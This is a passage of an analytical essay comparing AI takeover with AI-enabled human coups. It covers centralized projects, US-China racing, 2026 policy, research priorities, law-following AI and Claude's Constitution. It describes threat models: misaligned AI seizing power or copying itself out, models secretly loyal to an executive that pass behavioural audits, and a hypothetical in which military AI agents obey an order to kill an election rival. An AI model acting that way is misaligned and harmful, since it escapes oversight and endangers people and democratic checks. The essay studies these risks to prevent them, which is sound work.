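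Hadshar and Davidson dispute the view that centralization is inevitable because training AI will become too expensive for more than one developer. They argue that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Governments could also keep a leader from pulling too far ahead by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

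### Does a race with China justify a single project?

Many people who support an American project do so mainly because they want the United States to reach superintelligence before China. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that the first country to build superintelligence could overpower every other military. They argue that the prospect of such an advantage makes racing self-defeating.

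If Chinese leaders believe the same thing, they will see an American project as a threat to their country's survival and have a reason to attack its data centres before it succeeds. They may be less tempted if they can steal its research, but then America has no lead. Even without a war, AI that improves fast enough to overpower every rival leaves people little time to learn how to control it. If they do control it, the few people in charge will have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, and could use it to take over at home even if the project began as a way to defend democracy.

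Katzke and Futerman model the situation as a *trust dilemma*, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the other country holds back. A country can then expect:

- if it holds back: 10*p*
- if it races: 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

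Holding back is better if *p* is more than one ninth, or about 11 percent. Each side therefore needs only modest confidence in the other, and inspections don't have to be perfect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that self-interest could lead to a moratorium.

But the people who decide whether to race may not share their country's interests. A president who expected to rule the world personally might value winning alone at 12 instead of 2. He would then race even if he were certain that the other side would hold back. Katzke and Futerman count concentrated power as a drawback of racing, but a would-be dictator wants that power. Their argument for restraint is therefore more convincing where other people can still overrule the leader.

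How officials compare the two takeovers could also decide whether they race. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. They proceed because they consider Chinese domination as bad as losing control. By the break-even rule, they should wait if they consider Chinese domination less than half as bad and expect China to keep control of its AI.

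Katzke and Futerman expect a ban on superintelligence to be fairly easy to check, because building superintelligence would take huge data centres that satellites could see and would be separate from civilian AI. Rendall and colleagues are less confident about measuring AI progress, since AI is harder to count than missiles and tests of its abilities are often wrong. The separation from civilian AI also looks doubtful, because the companies closest to superintelligence now sell AI to the public. A Townhall opinion column, *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), cites an estimate that these companies spend less than 40 percent of their computing power on running AI for users. If so, inspectors would need to know what a data centre was doing as well as where it was.

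### A project run by several governments

A multilateral project might offer a better trade-off, because no single president would command it and its members would have less reason to race each other. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this idea, though Forethought describes most of the series as unfinished work that it doesn't plan to continue. One note in the series, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English and tentatively concludes that such a project is feasible and desirable.

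On Forethought's podcast, Hadshar discussed a version modelled on Intelsat, the international consortium that began running communications satellites in the 1960s. This version would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project. She also discussed voting rules for a US-led coalition.

The voting rules would matter a great deal. If America held 52 percent of the votes and a simple majority decided everything, its partners could share the profits but couldn't stop a coup. Suppose instead that three governments had to approve any change to whom the AI obeys. If each had an independent 20 percent chance of going along with a plot, there would be a 0.8 percent chance that all three would do so.

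A vote doesn't protect the other members if one member can ignore it, and America could ignore it if all the data centres were on its territory. Its partners would need some physical power of their own, such as control of some of the chips or of keys the AI needs to run.

Deciding which countries share control is also a problem. One commenter on the coup report worried about everyone outside the country that controls the AI, noting how little empathy people now show for those in starving or war-torn countries, and thought only United Nations control might be acceptable. A coalition of rich democracies would still exclude most of humanity, and the race with China would continue. Including China could end that race, but it would give an authoritarian government a share of the power.

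| Arrangement | Effect on racing | Main protection against human takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Competing companies | Strong pressure to race unless regulators reduce it | Rivals can expose and resist each other |
| One American project | Ends the race between American companies but may intensify the one with China | Laws and officials, which the project might become too powerful to obey |
| America and its allies | Ends races among members but not the one with China | Partners' votes, if they can enforce them |
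| A project that includes China | Could end the main international race | Each member's power to block the others |
| A verified halt | Stops the race while it lasts | Nobody has superintelligence |

### Would a halt need authoritarian governments?

A halt avoids giving superintelligence to anyone, at least for a while. But Tetraspace wouldn't exclude authoritarians from a halt, because it needs China's support. Tetraspace adds that the Chinese Communist Party would also have to stay calm if someone had to shut down a project in another unwilling country. "No authoritarians" is only one of many conditions that campaigners might want to attach, along with demands about immigration or sustainability, and each would lose the halt some supporters. China would likewise have to give up conditions of its own, such as a clause about Xi Jinping Thought.

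The case against this position is that governments would probably set up the halt, so they would also decide when to lift it and who could build superintelligence afterwards. Tetraspace worries that an authoritarian could capture the official project created to build it. Conscientious researchers might even work for him loyally and solve alignment on his behalf, because if they refused, he might hire someone incompetent and get everyone killed.

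Tetraspace suggests leaving this fight for later. That seems reasonable if the halt only stops research, since governments would remain about as powerful as before. It's riskier if the halt moves the world's best chips into a few state facilities, because it could then turn into a centralized project, and whoever controlled those facilities would have a head start when the halt ended.

### Where policy stood in December 2026

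By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had announced a halt or a joint project, and several American companies were still competing. Townhall's column describes growing pressure to slow down. After more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked outside companies in July, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, then called for slower gains in capability, and several rival executives backed him.

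The industry also asked for an exemption from antitrust law, which Townhall calls dubious. Companies may want one because an agreement between rivals to slow down could look like a cartel. Such an agreement might provide some of the extra time people hope to get from centralization, and it wouldn't require putting one organisation in charge. But the companies could also use it to keep out newcomers.

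At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). On 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to aim for independent board committees to review their compliance by that January date.

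CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes controls meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. These controls address one route to AI takeover, but none of the milestones is about a chief executive or president using an obedient model to seize power, though an outside auditor might notice an attempt.

Other developments pointed towards more central control. In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Il Giornale's *Trump, mossa strategica* compares the decision to the Manhattan Project and notes that it leaves Congress out, at least for now. The Force isn't a centralized project in the sense used here, because it doesn't replace AI companies.

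In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Ackerman argues for taking AI away from the "oligarchs" who own it. His follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), also warns that AI is becoming embedded in the security state. Nationalization would end the oligarchs' ownership but could embed AI more deeply in the security state, since the president would then control both the AI and the army.

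Cooperation with China remained limited. In September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) describe the talks only as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

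When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might restrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They announced no major breakthrough, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes a worsening dispute over American restrictions on chip exports. None of these measures limits how capable an AI either country may build, so they provide little of the assurance needed to resolve a trust dilemma.

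Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This could make a coup harder if it keeps many soldiers and officers in a position to refuse illegal orders. But involving only the dictator would satisfy the rule as Bessent described it.

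## How should the comparison change research priorities?

Being sure which takeover is worse isn't enough to decide which one to work on. Researchers also need to know how much expected harm their work would avert. That depends on how bad the takeover would be, how likely it is, how much anyone can do about it, and how many people are already working on it.

### Where should the next researcher go?

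Suppose that AI takeover loses 80 units of value and human takeover loses 40, both compared with a world that has no takeover. A thousand people work on preventing AI takeover and 20 on preventing human takeover. Each doubling of the workforce lowers the probability of AI takeover by 1 percentage point, or that of human takeover by half a point. In a field of *N* people, one more researcher averts

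loss × reduction per doubling × log₂(1 + 1/*N*)

The last term is the fraction of a doubling that one person adds. This gives:

- AI takeover: 80 × 0.01 × 0.00144 ≈ 0.0012 units
- human takeover: 40 × 0.005 × 0.0704 ≈ 0.0141 units

An additional researcher does about 12 times as much good working on human takeover as on AI takeover, even though human takeover is half as bad and harder to prevent. AI takeover would have to be more than 24 times as bad as human takeover for work on it to do more good.

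The advantage shrinks as more people work on human takeover. Once there were 250, the next researcher would do equal good in either field. If someone could reassign all 1,020 people, the best split would be 816 on AI takeover and 204 on human takeover. So a person can consistently believe that AI takeover deserves most of the researchers and that the next one should work on human takeover.

The least certain input is how much the work reduces risk. Forethought thinks countermeasures could make the risk of AI-enabled coups very low if people start on them now, but accepts that a powerful leader might remove many of them before seizing power. If each doubling lowered the probability of human takeover by only 0.04 points instead of 0.5, the next researcher should work on AI takeover.

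### Which work lowers both risks?

Many projects affect both risks, so we have to add up each project's effects on the two. Most measures Forethought recommends against coups would also make it harder for a misaligned AI to take over, although some would do so only under certain conditions.

| Line of work | Effect on AI takeover | Effect on human takeover | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment audits | Lowers it by finding bad goals before release | Lowers it if auditors also check whom the AI serves | Reduces both, if the auditors are independent |
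| Security of model weights | Lowers it by making it harder for an AI to copy itself out or for reckless groups to steal it | Lowers it by stopping thieves, and insiders too if the rules bind executives | Reduces both, if it binds executives |
| Detection of secret loyalties | Lowers it, because similar methods may reveal goals that nobody planted | Lowers it by exposing AI that secretly serves one person | Reduces both |
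| Transparency about capabilities | Lowers it by warning outsiders of danger, but may prompt rivals to race | Lowers it by showing who has a dangerous lead | Usually reduces both |
| Rules for government and military use | Lowers it by limiting the forces any one AI controls | Lowers it by limiting the forces any one person commands | Reduces both |
| Methods that make AI obey whoever controls it | Lowers it by keeping AI under control | Raises it by giving a usurper reliable helpers | May shift risk from AI takeover to human takeover |

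An AI that obeys its developer's chief executive in everything, including a coup, would pass an audit that tests only whether it follows instructions. Forethought therefore wants auditors to examine the training data and code as well as the model. This could reveal a planted loyalty even if the AI passes every behavioural test. It may be less useful for detecting accidental misalignment, which needn't leave such obvious traces. But nobody is trying to hide an accident, whereas a chief executive who plants a loyalty may also control the records that auditors examine.

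Security and transparency can conflict. If a company keeps its best AI secret, the AI is harder for thieves and foreign governments to copy, but the company's executives may be the only people who can use it. Forethought recommends both strong security and sharing the AI's abilities with several independent groups. A company can do both by letting outsiders use a model without giving them its weights.

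Whether obedience research is worthwhile depends on how much would be lost in each kind of takeover. Suppose it lowers the probability of AI takeover by 2 percentage points and raises that of human takeover by 1. In the earlier example where alignment is hard, AI takeover lost 8.5 units and human takeover lost 4, so the expected gain is 0.02 × 8.5 − 0.01 × 4 = 0.13 units. In the easy case, AI takeover lost only 2 units and human takeover still lost 4, so the effects cancel out.

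### What should AI be loyal to?

An obedient AI is easy to correct, but it would help someone who takes power illegitimately. If it acted on its own values instead, it could refuse, but nobody could correct it if those values were bad.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an AI has bad values and would take over if left free, and a 5 percent chance that its overseers would use an obedient AI to seize power. If we ignore cases where both go wrong, obedience is safer unless human takeover is more than four times as bad as AI takeover. If better tests cut the risk from the AI's values to 2 percent, independence is safer when human takeover is more than 0.4 times as bad as AI takeover. How much independence to give AI could therefore change as people get better at checking its values.

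One compromise is for AI to obey its users only within the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would hurt its boss. The paper compares a henchman to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit so the police won't search his car.

In one of the article's scenarios, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election tells a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human officers might have refused because they thought the order was wrong or feared prison. An AI agent that simply obeys orders has neither reason to refuse, so it has to be designed to follow the law. Courts also struggle to deter governments after the fact, because officials often have immunity. The article's most confident recommendation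 is therefore to require tests before a government uses an AI in a role where lawbreaking would be dangerous.

If developers could make AI reliably follow the law, that would also protect against AI takeover, since seizing power is illegal. But making AI follow the law is itself an alignment problem, and nobody knows how to guarantee that a very capable AI will follow any set of rules.

One reason to have AI follow the law, according to *Law-Following AI*, is that democratic laws have more legitimacy than values chosen by a few developers. Laws are also written down, and courts can settle disagreements about them. A commenter on *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure* argued that law adds little, because an AI that follows human preferences will already obey any law that is obviously a good idea. That may be true if the AI follows everyone's preferences, but not if it follows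 those of one person who wants to break the law.

### Can a usurper get round the law?

In the United States, the executive branch can issue legal interpretations that bind its own officials. If government AI has to accept those interpretations, a president could declare his own coup legal. But an AI that is free to reject them might overrule an elected president on a question where he is right.

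Developers could tell AI to predict what a court would decide, ignoring the possibility of bribed judges or a pardon. But courts rarely rule on many of the rules that restrain presidents. A single judge's mistake could also change the behaviour of every law-following AI at once, so *Law-Following AI* suggests that a panel of judges settle such disputes.

A usurper could also use gaps in the law. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains the AIs that do its engineering to follow any legal instruction. These AIs could then obey an order to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to the chief executive, because the order would be unethical but not illegal. Or a frightened parliament might change the law to cancel elections. Law-following AI offers little protection in these cases unless legislators close the gaps in time and the legislature stays independent.

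O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report further objections from a meeting of more than forty scholars. People tend to dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. An overly cautious AI weapon might refuse to attack a lawful target and endanger allied soldiers. Some participants worried that giving AI its own legal duties would draw attention away from the companies that build it. But few disputed that lawsuits would deter government AI agents less than they deter human officials. These objections therefore count more against making all AI follow all laws than against making government AI follow constitutional and criminal law.

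The proposal also gives AI legal duties without legal personhood, which Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls its central innovation. Some participants at the workshop thought that judging fairly whether an AI had broken the law would require giving it some rights too, such as a right to appeal. Others proposed letting AIs own property, so that misaligned ones would have a reason to trade with people instead of fighting them. Owning property might make AI takeover less likely, but it wouldn't stop an obedient AI from helping a dictator, and it could let a misaligned AI build up wealth and influence.

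### Refusing without resisting

Some AI companies already ask their models to refuse certain orders. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec instructed the company's models to comply with applicable laws. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train Claude, goes further by absolutely forbidding Claude from helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control of society, the economy or the military, even if Anthropic asks.

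Anthropic says Claude should judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or other checks still apply, and whether people are acting openly. It adds that Claude may value checks on power even where the law doesn't require them, because laws can change or fail to cover powerful AI. This addresses the problem of the frightened parliament, but it relies on the AI's own judgment.

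Anthropic limits the danger of that judgment by allowing Claude to refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent, but forbidding it to lie, sabotage its work or escape to stop its legitimate overseers from shutting it down. The absolute rules also restrict only Claude's own actions and don't require it to prevent other people's coups. If Claude mistakes a lawful order for part of a coup, it may leave a task undone, which could be serious in a war but is much less dangerous than an AI that fights its government.

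Anthropic describes Claude as one of the "many hands" that a power grab has traditionally needed. But human soldiers can decide separately, while copies of one AI model tend to act alike. Suppose a coup needs ten military units, and each has an 80 percent chance of obeying. If the units decide independently, all ten obey in about 11 percent of cases. If one AI model controls them all, all ten obey in 80 percent. If they are divided among three models whose responses are independent, the figure is 51 percent. This is a reason for governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends, though the suppliers' models could share weaknesses.

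A usurper could also retrain the AI. If someone steals Claude's weights, or a group inside Anthropic bypasses its official procedures, the constitution no longer requires Claude to support their control over it. This provision doesn't help if the official procedures approve the retraining. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that Anthropic doesn't say who is in charge of amendments to the constitution or who has to approve them.

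Legal scholars and other critics have raised similar concerns. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review essay, describes the encouragement of conscientious refusal as the most striking part of Claude's constitution. A Lawfare article objects that treating Claude as a good person hides the power of the company that builds and configures it. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the constitution as an alignment tool that doesn't legally bind Anthropic.

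These criticisms suggest practical research. Developers could require several people to approve any change to an AI's rules about power, keep records that executives can't erase, and let outside auditors test whether the AI still refuses to help someone seize power after retraining. Such checks would let people correct an AI's mistakes while making it harder for one person to use it to seize power.

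### Can we make a failed outcome less bad?

Some work is useful even if a takeover happens, because it makes the outcome less bad. If AI takeover has a 10 percent probability and would cause 80 units of harm, reducing that harm to 72 units lowers expected harm by 0.8 units, as much as reducing the probability to 9 percent would. This kind of work is more valuable the more likely a takeover is. But people who expect AI takeover often do so because they think developers can't control an AI's values, and if they're right, efforts to improve those values may not achieve much.

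Training an AI to be both obedient and good gives developers a backup if either fails. Anthropic hopes that obedience will prevent disaster if Claude's values are bad, and that good values will help if obedience fails. The same training could improve both. Davidson suggests that rewarding an AI for treating simulated colleagues well might make it less likely to seize power, and more likely to create a good future if it did seize power.

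Strong moral ambitions are riskier, because gaining power would help an AI achieve almost any ambition. Suppose that giving an AI a vision of a better world halves the loss from a takeover, from 80 units to 40, but also makes the AI more willing to take over. If the probability of takeover rises from 10 to 15 percent, expected harm falls from 8 units to 6. If it rises above 20 percent, the training does more harm than good. It might therefore be better for developers to teach an AI how to treat people than to give it a vision of a better world.

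It also makes sense to prevent the worst outcomes first, by removing spite and teaching AI not to cause extreme suffering even if its other values are wrong. The second measure would also make near-misses less dangerous.

Research on human takeover could include improving the advice that powerful people get from AI. Anthropic wants Claude to tell people things they may not want to hear and to help them reflect in ways they would endorse. A ruler could order a more flattering AI, but he might be less likely to do so if he had relied on honest advice for years before gaining power.

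AI could also warn a ruler before he does something that would prevent him from ever changing his mind. In the earlier example, a ruler had a 25 percent chance of asking for help with his values before he locked himself in. If warnings cut his daily chance of locking himself in by two thirds, that figure rises to 50 percent. Warnings would only help if they were good and he listened to them. Nobody knows how often that would happen, so research on them is a poor substitute for preventing the takeover.

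### Which priorities depend on the ranking?

Work that lowers both risks is worthwhile whichever takeover would be worse. This includes independent audits, security measures that constrain executives, detection of secret loyalties, and limits on how much military power any person or AI can command. Training AI to refuse to help with power grabs but accept shutdown would also lower both risks, if it works as intended. Removing spite from AI is also worthwhile on any plausible ranking, unless it makes the AI too easy for rivals to exploit.

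Even among projects that reduce both risks, which outcome is worse can affect which project should come first. Suppose one project lowers the probability of AI takeover by 2 percentage points and that of human takeover by 1, while another does the reverse. If they cost the same, the better project is the one that does more to prevent the worse outcome.

The ranking matters most for work that reduces one risk but increases the other. Research on pure obedience looks good to someone who thinks AI takeover is much worse, and a centralized AI project may too. Someone who thinks human takeover is much worse has more reason to work on legal limits and AI that can refuse its owners. People who give suffering great weight should care less about preventing an empty universe and more about keeping cruel or fanatical people away from obedient AI.

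Developers can sometimes avoid trading one risk for the other by combining projects. For example, obedience research might lower the probability of AI takeover by 2 percentage points but raise that of human takeover by 1. If stricter control over retraining lowers the probability of human takeover by 1.5 points, doing both projects reduces both risks. But the safeguards against human takeover have to come first, because someone who already commands a powerful and obedient AI could prevent anyone from adding them.
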